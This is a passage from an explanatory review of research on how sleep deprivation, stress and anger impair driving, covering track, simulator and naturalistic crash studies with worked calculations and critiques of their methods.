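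It is reasonable to apply findings from button-pressing tests to braking, though nobody has yet fully confirmed that they carry over. Ratcliff and Strayer gave 34 students the vigilance test and two simulated driving tasks, braking behind a car and steering round it. The model fitted nearly every student's data on all three tasks. Students with high drift rates on one task tended to have them on the others, with an average correlation of 0.44. However, none of them had gone without sleep for the experiment. Ratcliff and Strayer also applied the model to drivers talking on a phone and found a lower drift rate, a higher boundary or both. A long tail of slow braking responses could therefore mean that a driver is sleepy or on the phone.

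In *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* (Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues, 2026), 40 people stayed awake for 40 hours and then spent three hours in bed. Their reaction times recovered after the short night. In the hardest task, where they had to respond only to pictures that met two conditions, they still accumulated evidence slowly and made extra errors. Both problems went away after a full night's sleep. If driving resembles this task, a driver who naps for a few hours after a night shift could do well on a simple reaction test and still be slow to work out what is happening at a junction.

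### Lapses, microsleeps and late steering

Lim and Dinges report in *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* that researchers attribute slow responses after sleep loss largely to failures of vigilant attention, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. A lapse is a very late or missing response, and it can happen with the eyes open. A microsleep usually causes a lapse if something needs a response during it.

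At 110 km/h a car travels 30.6 metres per second, so it covers about 61 metres during a two-second microsleep. If the car is pointing just one degree away from the direction of the lane when the driver drops off, it will have moved sideways by

$$61\times\sin(1^\circ)\approx 1.07\text{ metres}$$

when she wakes. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 centimetres to spare on each side. On an empty road she might never know it had happened, apart from finding herself over the line. If the traffic ahead had started braking at the beginning of those two seconds, she would have lost 61 metres of stopping distance before her ordinary reaction time even began.

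Steering can get worse well before a driver falls asleep. To stay in a lane, a driver has to notice small errors and correct them, and in the diffusion model a drowsy driver takes longer to gather the evidence that the car is off course. If the car is pointing half a degree off course at the same speed, it moves sideways at about 27 centimetres per second. It will have drifted 13 centimetres if the driver responds after half a second, and 53 centimetres after two seconds. The larger error needs a larger turn of the wheel, which is easier to overdo, so the car swings back past the centre. Lane-position variability measures this weaving.

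### Sleepless drivers on a test track

Researchers can't send people who have missed a night's sleep onto a public motorway, so the strongest direct evidence comes from closed tracks. Cai, Manousakis and colleagues (2021), in *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, recruited 16 drivers aged 21 to 33 and 17 aged 50 to 65. Each participant drove an ordinary hatchback round a track for two hours, twice, at least a week apart. One drive began five hours after waking from a normal night's sleep, and the other after 29 hours awake. Both started between 11 am and 2 pm.

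The track had bends, traffic lights and a give-way junction. A driving instructor sat in the passenger seat and did not know whether the driver had slept. He intervened if a collision was imminent, and the researchers counted each intervention as a near-crash. He ended the drive if he thought the driver could no longer control the car safely. The researchers counted a lane departure when at least two wheels crossed the line and two of three scorers agreed.

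| | Younger, rested | Younger, 29 hours awake | Older, rested | Older, 29 hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per 15 minutes | 0.22 | 2.47 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Drivers with a near-crash | 0 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 0 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Drives ended early | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Average sleepiness rating (KSS) | 3.43 | 7.10 | 3.60 | 6.55 |

In a statistical model, sleep loss multiplied the rate of lane departures by 7.4 in the younger drivers (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 19.7) and by 3.5 in the older drivers (1.4 to 9.0). The difference between the two increases was not significant (p = 0.28), so it is unclear whether sleep loss affected the younger drivers more on this measure. The near-crashes are better evidence of an age difference, because the younger drivers had 11 of the 14, which would be unlikely if age made no difference (p = 0.013).

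The younger drivers also got into trouble sooner. Their near-crashes began after 15 minutes and the instructor started ending their drives after 30, but did not stop any older driver until 67 minutes in. Cai and colleagues compare this with an earlier study in which shift workers drove on a test track after a night shift. More than a third of those drivers had a near-crash and the instructors stopped 44% of the drives, but the serious events came only after about 45 minutes.

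The older drivers' lane departures are harder to explain. Eyelid closure rose clearly only in the younger group, so the older drivers may not have been nodding off. Cai and colleagues speculate that sleep loss made them more distractible. If so, a camera that monitors only eyelid closure might miss the problem. The older group also averaged 38 years of driving experience, compared with fewer than six for the younger group, so the study can't separate the effects of age from those of experience.

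The test conditions may have made sleepy driving look better or worse than it is on a real commute. A technician asked for a sleepiness rating every 15 minutes, and the drivers stopped for about a minute every half hour, both of which could wake them a little. On the other hand, the track had no traffic to keep them interested, and few people drive after 29 hours awake.

Other research on young drivers has given less consistent results. Shekari Soleimanloo, White and colleagues (2017) reviewed 16 studies in *The effects of sleep loss on young drivers’ performance*. Only half of the studies that measured lane keeping found it significantly worse. Crashes increased after repeated short nights, but the findings on crashes and speed after whole nights without sleep conflicted. They rated the evidence as low quality, partly because the samples were small. They also cite an expert panel's conclusion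 that losing three to five hours' sleep in the previous 24 hours is enough to impair a driver.

### Where sleepy drivers look

Sleepy drivers can look in the wrong places even with their eyes open. Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues (2018), in *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers*, recorded the eye movements of nine people during two-hour drives on a track, with and without a night's sleep. After the sleepless night, the drivers fixed their gaze 61 times a minute instead of 77, and their eyes made longer jumps between fixations.

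To describe the overall pattern, Shiferaw and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If $p_i$ is the share of fixations that land in area $i$ of the scene, then stationary gaze entropy is

$$H_s=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

A driver who looks only at the road ahead has a stationary entropy of zero. If 70% of her fixations are on the road and the rest are split equally between two mirrors and the dashboard, her stationary entropy is about 1.36 bits, and if she looks at all four areas equally often, it is 2 bits. Transition entropy measures how hard it is to predict where she will look next. A driver who always looked at the road, a mirror and the dashboard in that order would have fairly high stationary entropy but zero transition entropy, because each glance would be fully predictable from the one before.

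Both measures rose after sleep loss, so the drivers' glances became more scattered and less orderly. Lane departures became 3.8 times as frequent (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.9), and in the drives after sleep loss their rate rose about 7% with every five minutes at the wheel. In a model that also included sleep loss, driving time and the other eye measures, each 1% rise in stationary entropy was associated with 7% higher odds of a lane departure.

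Adding all the eye measures only modestly improved a model that already included whether the driver had slept and how long she had been driving. The chance that the model would assign a higher risk to a minute with a lane departure than to one without rose from 75% to 79%. The model compared glances with lane departures in the same minute, so a driver may have started looking around because she had just felt the car cross the line. With nine drivers, one or two unusual people could shift the result.

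Watling and Home found in *Hazard Perception Performance and Visual Scanning Behaviours* that sleepy people's gaze narrowed. They gave 32 young adults an hour-long hazard perception test at nine in the morning, once after normal sleep and once after getting up two hours early. The participants' horizontal and vertical range of eye movement shrank over the hour, sooner and further after the short night.

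Watling and Home suggest that people are less aroused in a laboratory than on the road, which could account for the difference. It could also be because their participants watched a screen, with nothing to see beyond its edges, while drivers on a track can look out of a side window. The amount of sleep loss may matter too, since their participants had lost two hours' sleep rather than a whole night's. Until a study compares the two amounts of sleep loss in the same setting, it is too simple to say that sleepiness causes tunnel vision.

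The narrowing is also awkward for Easterbrook's theory, if one takes narrowing as a distinctive sign of high arousal, because Watling and Home's participants were drowsy and their gaze still narrowed. Watling and Home attribute this to a shortage of mental resources, the explanation that Chong and Baldwin are sceptical of.

### Whether experience protects a sleepy driver

Watling and Home's participants also became slower at spotting hazards. After normal sleep, they spotted hazards at a steady speed for the first forty minutes and slowed only in the last twenty. After the short night, they were slower from the start and got worse as early as the second twenty minutes. The difference between the two patterns had a partial eta squared of 0.12, meaning that it accounted for 12% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects. For vertical scanning, the figure was 0.35. Two hours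 of lost sleep is less than the three to five hours that the expert panel named, so hazard perception may suffer at a level of sleep loss that many people would consider normal.

Those participants were all under 25. *Hazard perception in novice and experienced drivers* (Smith, Horswill and colleagues, 2009) tested 32 novices aged 17 to 24 and 30 experienced drivers aged 28 to 36, some at 10 a.m. and others at 3 a.m. The novices were significantly slower to respond to hazards at night, while the experienced drivers hardly changed. The Australian government's version of the study, *Sleepiness and hazard perception while driving*, reports no overall effect of sleepiness across the two groups.

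One plausible reason is that experienced drivers anticipate hazards partly out of habit. They know that a child may follow a ball into the road, so they need less evidence before they react. But the experienced drivers were also older, and Cai and colleagues' results suggest that age itself may matter. Different people took the test by day and by night, and the night group was only mildly sleepy.

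In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 30 taxi drivers who had been awake for at least 24 hours with 30 who had slept normally. The drivers watched 24 film clips. Half contained overt hazards, which stay in view as they develop, and half contained covert hazards, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle until almost the last moment.

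The sleepless taxi drivers responded more slowly to covert hazards and faster to overt ones, and both effects were large (partial eta squared 0.39 and 0.35). Sun and colleagues measured response time from when the driver first looked at the hazard, not from when it appeared, and the sleepless drivers took longer to look at hazards of both kinds. By the time they looked at an overt hazard, it had been developing for longer, so it may have been more obviously dangerous and quicker to judge. Their faster clicks therefore do not show that they were better at dealing with overt hazards or would have braked any earlier.

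The two groups of taxi drivers may also have differed before the sleep loss. Fourteen drivers in the sleepless group had committed traffic violations in the previous two years, compared with seven in the other group.

The studies suggest that experience, or the age that comes with it, protects drivers from the effects of mild sleepiness when they are watching for familiar kinds of danger. But taxi drivers still reacted late to hidden hazards after a night awake, and older drivers still crossed lane markings three and a half times as often. Sun and colleagues tested no novices, so experience may still have reduced the effect they measured.

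### Whether drivers know they are sleepy

At first sight, *Moderate-to-Severe OSA and Objective Drowsiness Are Associated with Driving-Related Accidents* (Aksoy, Arbatli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sleepy drivers can't reliably tell that they are unsafe, which would give cars more reason to monitor them. The study followed 51 professional drivers being assessed for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. After a night in the sleep laboratory, they drove a simulator for 50 minutes along a dull two-way road.

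A camera monitored each man's eyes to estimate how long he was drowsy. This estimate correlated with his number of drowsiness-related accidents (r = 0.46), but his score on the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, a questionnaire about how easily he dozes off in everyday situations, did not (r = −0.02). Of the drivers with moderate or severe apnoea, 72% had such an accident, compared with 40% of the others, although the two groups had similar Epworth scores.

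On the Epworth scale, however, drivers rate their sleepiness over the past few weeks. The study therefore shows that a man's general opinion of his sleepiness doesn't predict how he will drive on a particular morning, but he may still be able to feel himself getting sleepy at the wheel. These men also had a reason to play down their symptoms, since a professional driver who admits to dozing off may lose his licence.

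The correlation with measured drowsiness also has a weakness, because Aksoy and colleagues counted an accident as drowsiness-related if it happened during a drowsy episode or within 30 seconds of one. A driver who was drowsy for most of the session would therefore have nearly all his accidents counted, whatever caused them. The researchers correctly reply that the camera and the simulator were separate measuring systems, but accidents with other causes could still be counted. When they included accidents of every kind, apnoea was still associated with a higher risk, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

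By contrast, in three studies that collected ratings during a drive, people felt sleepy or fatigued before any measurable decline, as a useful warning requires. Cai and colleagues' drivers rated themselves much sleepier after the night awake, and their ratings started to rise after 15 to 30 minutes of driving, somewhat before the marked rise in eyelid closure. In Watling and Home's study, well-rested people felt sleepier during the first forty minutes but still spotted hazards as quickly as before. Ma and colleagues' professional drivers also felt fatigued while their lane keeping held steady.

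Drivers who feel sleepy may not know how dangerous their sleepiness is. After 29 hours awake, the younger drivers in Cai and colleagues' study rated themselves an average of 7.1 on the Karolinska scale, close to the step described as sleepy but able to stay alert without effort. On average, they rated their likelihood of falling asleep in the next five minutes near the middle of the scale, slightly toward unlikely. But the instructor stopped more than half of them before the two-hour drive was over.

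## How stress, anger and other emotions change perception and decisions

The nurse is unlikely to nod off in the first few minutes after the lorry swings out. She is alert and ready to brake, but she could still drive dangerously because emotion can change what she notices, how risky she thinks a manoeuvre is, or what she is trying to achieve.

### Three routes from emotion to driving

Her attention may narrow, as Easterbrook proposed, so that she watches the lorry closely and misses a motorcycle coming up behind her. Her judgement of risk may change, so that she sees the motorcycle but thinks she has more room than she does. Or her goals may change, so that she sees the motorcycle and judges the distance correctly but cares more than before about getting past the lorry or punishing its driver.

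Suppose she leaves the motorway and waits to turn across oncoming traffic. In a simple model, she goes when

$$p(g)\,C<B,$$

where $p(g)$ is her estimate of the chance of a collision if she takes a gap of $g$ seconds, $C$ is how bad she thinks a collision would be, and $B$ is how much she wants to stop waiting. If her estimate of the danger halves with every extra second, so that $p(g)=p_0\,2^{-g}$, the shortest gap she will accept is

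$$g^*=\log_2\frac{p_0C}{B}.$$

If anger halves $p_0$, she accepts a gap one second shorter. If being in a hurry doubles $B$, she also accepts a gap one second shorter. Researchers who measure only the gap therefore can't tell whether she misjudged the danger or was impatient. Narrowed attention might not change the gap at all. If she fails to notice a cyclist crossing the side road, he never enters her estimate, and she pulls out into a gap that is safe only with respect to the oncoming cars. (The halving is an invented convenience, but any rule in which longer gaps seem safer gives the same ambiguity.)

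For a car that adapts to its driver, it matters whether emotion has changed what the driver sees or what the driver decides. An earlier warning about a cyclist would help a driver who had not seen him, but it would do little for one who had seen him and decided to go anyway.

### Anger, fear and sadness at the same arousal

Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activating, so a car that measured only arousal and valence would place them close together. They differ in how much control the person feels, which is the third axis of the circumplex model. Shangguan and colleagues connect this difference to appraisal theory, according to which emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event and prepare that person to respond to possible harm or benefit.

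If the nurse thinks "that could happen again and I couldn't stop it", she is frightened and will probably drop back. If she thinks "he did that to me", she is angry and may close up behind the lorry. Studies that Shangguan and colleagues review have repeatedly linked anger to higher and more variable speed and to more errors than fear. But fear doesn't reliably make people careful. The same review links anxiety to failing to check mirrors or give way to oncoming traffic.

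Sadness usually involves less arousal, but someone who has just had terrible news can be both sad and highly agitated. Nobody on the road caused her loss, so she has no one to retaliate against, and she is more likely to be thinking about something other than driving. She may still speed. *Driver’s Visual Attention Characteristics and Their Emotional Influencing Mechanism* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of taxi drivers at work in which both anger and sadness went with higher speeds, while happiness and relaxation made no significant difference. A wish to retaliate can't easily explain the sad drivers' speed. Perhaps they were checking the speedometer less, or a day with few fares had made them both sad and hurried.

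Milder everyday moods may have little effect. In *Understanding the Interactions Between Driving Behavior and Well-being in Daily Driving*, ten commuters rated how happy and how awake they felt before each of 1,638 trips. They drove more slowly and made fewer sudden manoeuvres when they felt more awake, but happiness before the trip had no detectable effect. The commuters gave ratings only at the start and end of a trip, so the ratings could have missed a burst of anger in the middle.

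### More steering but smaller lane departures

Pavlidis and colleagues carried out one of the more thorough attempts to separate emotional stress from other kinds. They analysed 59 drivers, half of them aged 18 to 27 and half over 60, in a high-fidelity simulator. A thermal camera measured perspiration around each driver's nose and upper lip as an index of arousal. (They had to drop nine men because facial hair hid the signal.)

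Each person drove the same 10.9 km of highway four times. The highway had a 70 km/h speed limit, roadworks alongside and heavy oncoming traffic. On one drive, they had no extra task. On another, an experimenter asked them mathematical and analytical questions, and on another, emotionally stirring questions that became more pointed as the drive went on. On the other drive, they texted back words that appeared on a phone. The order of the drives was random, and participants did each extra task in two periods of about 160 seconds each.

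The researchers recorded how far drivers turned the wheel on average, in either direction, and the furthest the car strayed to each side. Nearly all of the road was straight, so drivers should hardly have needed to steer. The table compares each task with the same stretch of the drive that had no extra task.

| Extra task | Arousal | Steering | Furthest the car strayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and analytical questions | Higher | More | Less in one of the two periods |
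| Emotional questions | Higher | More | Less in both periods |
| Texting | Higher | More | Further in both periods |

Drivers who were answering questions therefore turned the wheel more but stayed closer to their lane. To explain this, Pavlidis and colleagues propose that arousal makes the hands jerk at the wheel, and that the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region involved in resolving conflicts between responses, counteracts the jerks before the car drifts. This correction requires the driver to see what the car is doing, so the jerks go uncorrected when she looks down to text.

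The texting result fits this account, but it would also fit almost any other, since people steer badly when they aren't looking at the road. The researchers did not measure brain activity, so the role of the anterior cingulate cortex is a conjecture. They acknowledge that practice may have affected the results despite the random order, and that extreme emotion would almost certainly make driving less safe.

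The emotional questions may also have stirred little emotion. Drivers rated the drive with these questions as more mentally demanding, more rushed and more effortful than the drive without a task, but not significantly more frustrating. They had to think of answers and say them aloud, as they did with the mathematics. The smaller lane departures could therefore have come from the mental work of conversation, with emotion adding little.

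In a final drive, 33 of the participants texted while answering mathematical, analytical and emotional questions, and 26 drove without distraction. The distracted group strayed far from their lane. Then, as each driver waited at a red light, the car accelerated by itself towards another car in the junction and the brake did not work. The driver had five seconds to avoid a collision. Earlier distraction, arousal and age made no significant difference to who crashed. Pavlidis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the correcting mechanism is too slow to help in a sudden emergency. But almost everyone crashed, so the test had little chance of revealing a difference between the groups.

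### The rival explanation from gaze

Another explanation is that the extra steering improved lane keeping. Li, Markkula and colleagues (2018) tested three versions of this idea in *Is Improved Lane Keeping during Cognitive Load Caused by Increased Physical Arousal*. Arousal might make drivers respond sooner to small errors. Looking more at the centre of the road might help them see those errors. Or a steady gaze might keep the car straight by itself, since people tend to steer where they look.

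The analysis covered 27 people who followed a car along a straight simulated city road at about 55 km/h. In the hardest task, drivers heard ten digits in 34 seconds and, after each, had to say the one they had heard two digits earlier. During this task, their lane-position variability was about 3.5 cm lower than the 16.7 cm estimated for ordinary driving, or roughly a fifth less.

The order of events supports the idea that small steering corrections improved lane keeping. As soon as the task began, the arousal index, based on fluctuations in skin conductance, rose by 44.5% and the horizontal spread of gaze shrank by 39.2%. The small corrections became significantly more frequent about 5 seconds later, and lane-position variability fell significantly after about 12 seconds. These times are approximate because each value summarised a 20-second window.

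Arousal and gaze each helped to predict how often a driver made small corrections. Corrections and gaze each helped to predict lane keeping, but adding arousal did not clearly improve the prediction (p = 0.051). Li and colleagues conclude that all three mechanisms may be at work. Adding gaze to the corrections raised the share of variation explained only from 41% to 42%, so the statistical evidence for a separate effect of gaze is modest. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which mental load improved lane keeping without concentrating drivers' gaze, or while the experimenters controlled where drivers looked, so gaze can't be the whole explanation.

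Pavlidis and his colleagues see the extra steering as an erratic reaction that the brain has to cancel out, while Li and her colleagues think it keeps the car straight. In a simulated crosswind experiment reported in *Lane keeping under cognitive load*, drivers who were also doing a memory task matched their steering more closely to the strength of the wind, and their position in the lane varied less. This favours Li's view, because merely erratic steering would not have followed the wind more closely.

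This doesn't settle what happened during the emotional questions. Li and colleagues gave their drivers digits to remember and did not try to upset them, while Pavlidis and colleagues reported no gaze data. The teams also measured different things. Many small corrections or a few large ones could increase the average steering angle, and only many small corrections would match what Li and colleagues found.

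Li and colleagues' results also pose a problem for the simplest version of Easterbrook's theory. If arousal narrows attention, gaze should tend to be narrowest in the recordings with the highest arousal, but the two measures had no significant relationship. Mental load seemed to affect them separately. Attention can narrow while the eyes keep moving, so the theory could still hold, but a camera in a car tracks only the eyes and would miss that narrowing.

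A driver who stares at the centre of the road may keep her lane well but be slow to see a car coming out of a side road. Good lane keeping is therefore weak evidence that a stressed driver is safe, and a car that judged impairment by how much she weaves could rate her driving as better than usual.

### Angry drivers at junctions

He, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating the effect of different lighting conditions on left-turn driving behavior*, measured the accepted gap directly. Sixteen drivers watched five-minute films shot from the driver's seat. In the films, another car cut in without signalling, blocked the way for about three minutes and drove off after its driver threw rubbish out of the window. The drivers then turned left across oncoming traffic in a simulator, once in a daytime scene and once in a night scene. Sixteen others made the same turns without watching the films.

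The angry drivers accepted an average gap of 5.06 seconds, compared with 5.97 for the others. Oncoming cars were travelling at 30 km/h, so the 0.91-second difference is about 7.6 metres of road. The angry drivers also left less time between their own car and the oncoming one where their paths crossed, 3.59 seconds instead of 4.25.

He and colleagues suggest that the angry drivers had tunnel vision and missed important information at the edges of the scene. They cite earlier work in which anger narrowed drivers' visual attention. But their own study measured timing, and drivers with normal vision would also accept shorter gaps if they were impatient or thought the turn less dangerous. The oncoming car was in plain view, and impatience seems at least as likely an explanation, since the drivers had just watched three minutes of being held up on film.

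A more serious problem is that the control group watched no film. Watching someone drive badly for five minutes could affect people in ways other than making them angry, for example by making close calls seem normal. A film of uneventful traffic would have been a better comparison. The analysis also treated the 64 drives as coming from 64 different people, although each person drove twice, and this can make a result look more certain than it is.

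Darkness had a larger effect than anger in this experiment. Average gaps were 4.75 seconds at night and 6.28 by day. But the angry group always drove by day first and at night second, so practice may explain part of the difference between their day and night gaps. Their night film also included glare from oncoming headlights.

### When anger improves visual identification

Anger sometimes helps people identify what is in front of them. Liu and colleagues used pictures, memories, rewards, games and videos to try to put 43 drivers into eight emotional states and a neutral one. In each state, the participants drove in a simulator while identifying pictures on separate screens. In one task, they saw a picture of seven vehicles of various types, then another, and had to say whether the proportion of each type was the same in both.

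| State | Correct answers | Average time looking at the second picture |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.0% | 2.29 s |
| Anger | 76.0% | 2.25 s |
| Anxiety | 61.2% | 2.48 s |
| Fear | 53.5% | 2.49 s |

Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the frightened drivers did little better than chance. The angry drivers were more accurate and slightly quicker. Liu and colleagues suggest that the body may improve perception to offset the risks that angry people take. This could explain why some researchers find that anger increases aggressive driving without increasing errors.

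The data only weakly support this conclusion. With 43 people and three comparisons each, the percentages correspond to 89 correct answers out of 129 in the neutral state and 98 in the angry one. Anger didn't significantly improve accuracy in either of the other two tasks, one with a single picture and one with small pictures on three screens. The researchers tested 48 differences from the neutral state, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance. The emotions were also weak. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how successfully the methods had produced the intended emotion, anger averaged 1.56 and fear 1.28.

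Even if the improvement is real, comparing pictures on a screen is very different from noticing a child between parked cars. Someone comparing pictures knows where to look and what to look for, but a driver on a real street has to search for the danger.

But fear can help when people are looking for danger. In *Understanding How Negative Emotions Affect Hazard Assessment Abilities in Construction*, participants identified hazards on building sites correctly 65.2% of the time when frightened, 59.6% when angry and 54.9% when neutral. They also responded fastest when frightened. Fear may prepare people to look for threats, which would help them find hazards but distract them from counting vehicle types. If so, results from neutral pictures are a poor guide to how a frightened driver would do on a hazard perception test.

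### The pooled evidence on anger

Individual experiments on anger are small, so pooled results are useful. A 2016 meta-analysis of 51 studies found that driving anger correlated at 0.31 with aggressive driving, 0.24 with risky driving and 0.18 with driving errors. Squaring these correlations shows that driving anger shares about 10% of its variation with aggressive driving, 6% with risky driving and 3% with errors. The link with risky driving was stronger in younger drivers.

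The pattern suggests that anger changes what drivers choose to do more than how well they do it. In *Driving Anger, Aberrant Driving Behaviors, and Road Crash Risk*, driving anger similarly explained about 36% of the variation in emotional violations and 21% in deliberate violations, but only 7% in errors.

The cause of people's anger also mattered. Those who got angry when something blocked their progress, or when someone made a hostile gesture, reported more violations and errors of every kind. Those who got angry when other people endangered them committed fewer deliberate violations. They may care about the rules and resent people who break them. The nurse's anger at the lorry that nearly hit her could be of this kind, but a car that detected only that she was angry could not distinguish it from anger at a slow tractor.

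*The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance*, a separate meta-analysis of 34 studies with 1,731 participants, examined behaviour rather than emotion. It found that aggressive drivers went faster than control drivers. According to the science magazine Cosmos, the difference was 5.32 km/h, and aggressive drivers made 2.51 more errors on average. This result is partly circular, because speeding counts as aggressive driving and exceeding the speed limit was also counted as an error. The meta-analysis compared aggressive driving with ordinary driving, but did not measure how often angry people drive aggressively.

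### Stressed drivers in cars and trucks

Time pressure affects a driver's goals more directly than most stressors do, because it gives the driver a reason to hurry. *The Impact of Perceived Stress on the Driving Performance of Car Drivers* (Peters, Khattak and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator study at Hasselt University in Belgium that used time pressure. Twenty-seven people drove a 19 km route while imagining that they had to visit shops before a party. They then drove the same route with 12 stressful events, such as a traffic jam and a car appearing from behind a building. A face on the screen turned from green to yellow to red to suggest that they were falling behind schedule, but the researchers had set the colour changes in advance.

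On a scale from 0 to 10, average stress was between 2.0 and 2.4 on the first drive and between 3.4 and 4.4 on the second. The researchers checked whether the effect carried over to ordinary driving by analysing stretches without events and places where the speed limit changed.

| Stretch of road | Average speed, first drive | Average speed, stressful drive |
|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h road with no events, early in the drive | 89.3 km/h | 90.6 km/h |
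| Last 100 m before the limit rises from 70 to 90 | 73.2 km/h | 78.0 km/h |
| Last 100 m before the limit falls from 70 to 50 | 59.4 km/h | 65.6 km/h |
| First 100 m after the limit falls to 50 | 52.1 km/h | 56.6 km/h |

On stretches without events, stress typically raised speed by only about 1 km/h. Near changes in the limit, stressed drivers sped up earlier and slowed down later, and they braked about twice as hard just after the limit fell to 50 km/h. A car at 65.6 km/h has about 22% more kinetic energy than one at 59.4 km/h, so the later braking could matter if someone stepped into the road near the start of the slower zone. Lane-position variability did not change significantly.

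People trying to save time would likely make these changes whether or not they felt stressed. To separate the effects of stress from those of hurrying, the researchers would need a stressed group with no reason to hurry, such as one that faced the same events without a deadline.

Peters and colleagues always put the stressful drive second because they worried that stress would carry over into a later calm drive. Familiarity with the route could therefore explain some of the extra speed. During the first drive, however, people drove slightly slower in the last part than in the first part on the 70 and 90 km/h roads, so getting used to the simulator did not by itself make them speed up.

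The same team repeated the approach with 27 professional truck drivers in *The impact of acute stress on simulated driving performance* (Peters, Khattak and colleagues, 2026). The drivers completed a neutral route in a truck simulator, then a stressful one with time pressure. On the stressful route, they too drove faster and accelerated and braked more harshly, but their lane position varied less. These changes are consistent with stress raising their arousal and also making them hurry. Because the stressful route always came second, practice could also have steadied their steering.

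How researchers measure speed also affects what they find. *Tracking risk-taking behind the wheel*, a pilot study in a truck simulator, found that the difference between a driver's highest and lowest speed was the most reliable measure tested (reliability coefficient 0.71) and was related to drivers' past traffic violations. This fits the car study, where average speed on ordinary stretches barely changed and most of the effect appeared where drivers had to adjust their speed.

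### How far simulator anger resembles anger on the road

Some researchers make people angry with a film or a provoking event in traffic, while others ask them to relive an infuriating memory. *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* treats these as separate sources of anger, because a driver may already be angry from an argument at home or get angry at someone on the road. The source could change how anger affects driving. A driver who is angry at another driver can retaliate, but one who is angry with her manager can only brood, which would be more likely to distract her than to make her tailgate.

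Anger also fades while researchers are measuring its effects. In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated their anger at 3.25 out of 7 before the film, 6.06 after it and 4.09 after the drive, by which time about 70% of the increase had gone. The results of a short experiment may therefore reflect both anger and recovery from it, although real drivers calm down too.

Drivers might feel less anger in a simulator than on the road because nobody has really endangered or insulted them. But they might also act on their anger more freely, because they don't risk injury and the other driver can't get out of his car to confront them. Without comparisons of the same drivers in both settings, it's unclear which effect is stronger.

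Small samples add a further bias. With 16 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is large. Smaller true effects reach significance mainly in experiments that happen to overestimate them. If journals publish mostly significant results, the published effects of anger will be too large on average.

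Much of the pooled evidence has a different weakness, in that it compares people who get angry easily with people who don't. Demir, Demir and Özkan (2016) describe driver anger as an "individual difference variable", and *Meta-analysis of the correlation between personality characteristics and risky driving behaviors* analyses it alongside neuroticism and sensation seeking. If an irritable driver always drove fast and a placid one always drove slowly, anger and speed would be correlated across the two even if neither drove differently when angry. A car that responds to its driver's state needs data on how the same person changes from one moment to the next, which a questionnaire about her usual temper can't provide.

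A driver's lasting traits can still affect how they respond to a temporary state. In a simulator study of 40 people, Shangguan and colleagues found that drivers' arousal changed how extraversion related to their driving. Pavlidis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between drivers' general anxiety and their arousal, steering or lane departures, though none of the participants had extreme scores.

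People also differ in what they do with their anger. In *Expressing Anger Is More Dangerous than Feeling Angry when Driving*, drivers who were easily angered reported more speeding but no more accidents. The way drivers expressed their anger was more closely tied to dangerous driving. Two drivers could be equally furious with the same lorry, but one might swear at it from a safe distance while the other pulls out to cut it off. Measuring the gap each driver leaves to the lorry would distinguish them even though their level of anger is the same.

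## How much crash risk each state carries on real roads

Experiments on test tracks and in simulators can measure how badly people drive when sleepy or angry. The number of crashes also depends on how much time people spend driving in that state. To learn that, researchers have to film people on everyday trips for long enough to record some crashes.

### Filming ordinary drivers

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' own cars and leave them there for months. The largest such study followed about 3,500 drivers in six parts of the United States between 2010 and 2013, for the government's second Strategic Highway Research Program.

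*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) explains how researchers turned 5.5 million recorded trips into usable data. Four cameras filmed the driver's face, the driver's hands, the road ahead and the road behind, while other equipment logged speed, braking and radar readings. Algorithms searched the recordings for signs of a crash, such as sudden deceleration, and staff watched the flagged clips, confirming 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. For comparison, the team drew about 20,000 random clips of driving, called baselines, taking more from people who drove more.

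Tom Dingus's group at Virginia Tech then analysed the 905 crashes that caused injury or property damage and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. Earlier naturalistic studies had recorded so few crashes that researchers had to include near-crashes to estimate risk, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database*.

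### Comparing crashes with ordinary driving

Nobody could code the driver's state throughout 5.5 million trips. The researchers instead compared how common a state was just before crashes with how common it was in the baselines. If $a$ crash clips show the state and $b$ don't, while $c$ baselines show it and $d$ don't, then the odds ratio is

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}.$$

Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors* gives counts from a slightly later version of the database. Coders saw some impairment (drowsiness, apparent intoxication or visible emotion) in 58 of 834 crashes and 381 of 19,998 baselines, an odds ratio of about 3.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 2.9 to 5.1). Because crashes are rare, this means impaired drivers were nearly four times as likely to crash.

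Dingus's group published a higher figure, 5.2, for all impairments together, as NEJM Clinician reports. Much of the difference probably comes from the baseline. Dingus's group compared impaired driving with "model driving", in which the driver was alert, attentive and sober. The calculation above compares impaired driving with all unimpaired driving, including driving while on the phone.

Drivers who were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated had nearly ten times the crash risk of model drivers, but people rarely drove in that state. Macek (2026) reports in *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* that all impairments together made up 1.92% of baseline driving, and drowsiness alone made up 1.57%. Unless drivers were often drowsy and visibly emotional at once, visible emotion was present in at most 0.35% of driving, or about a minute in every five hours.

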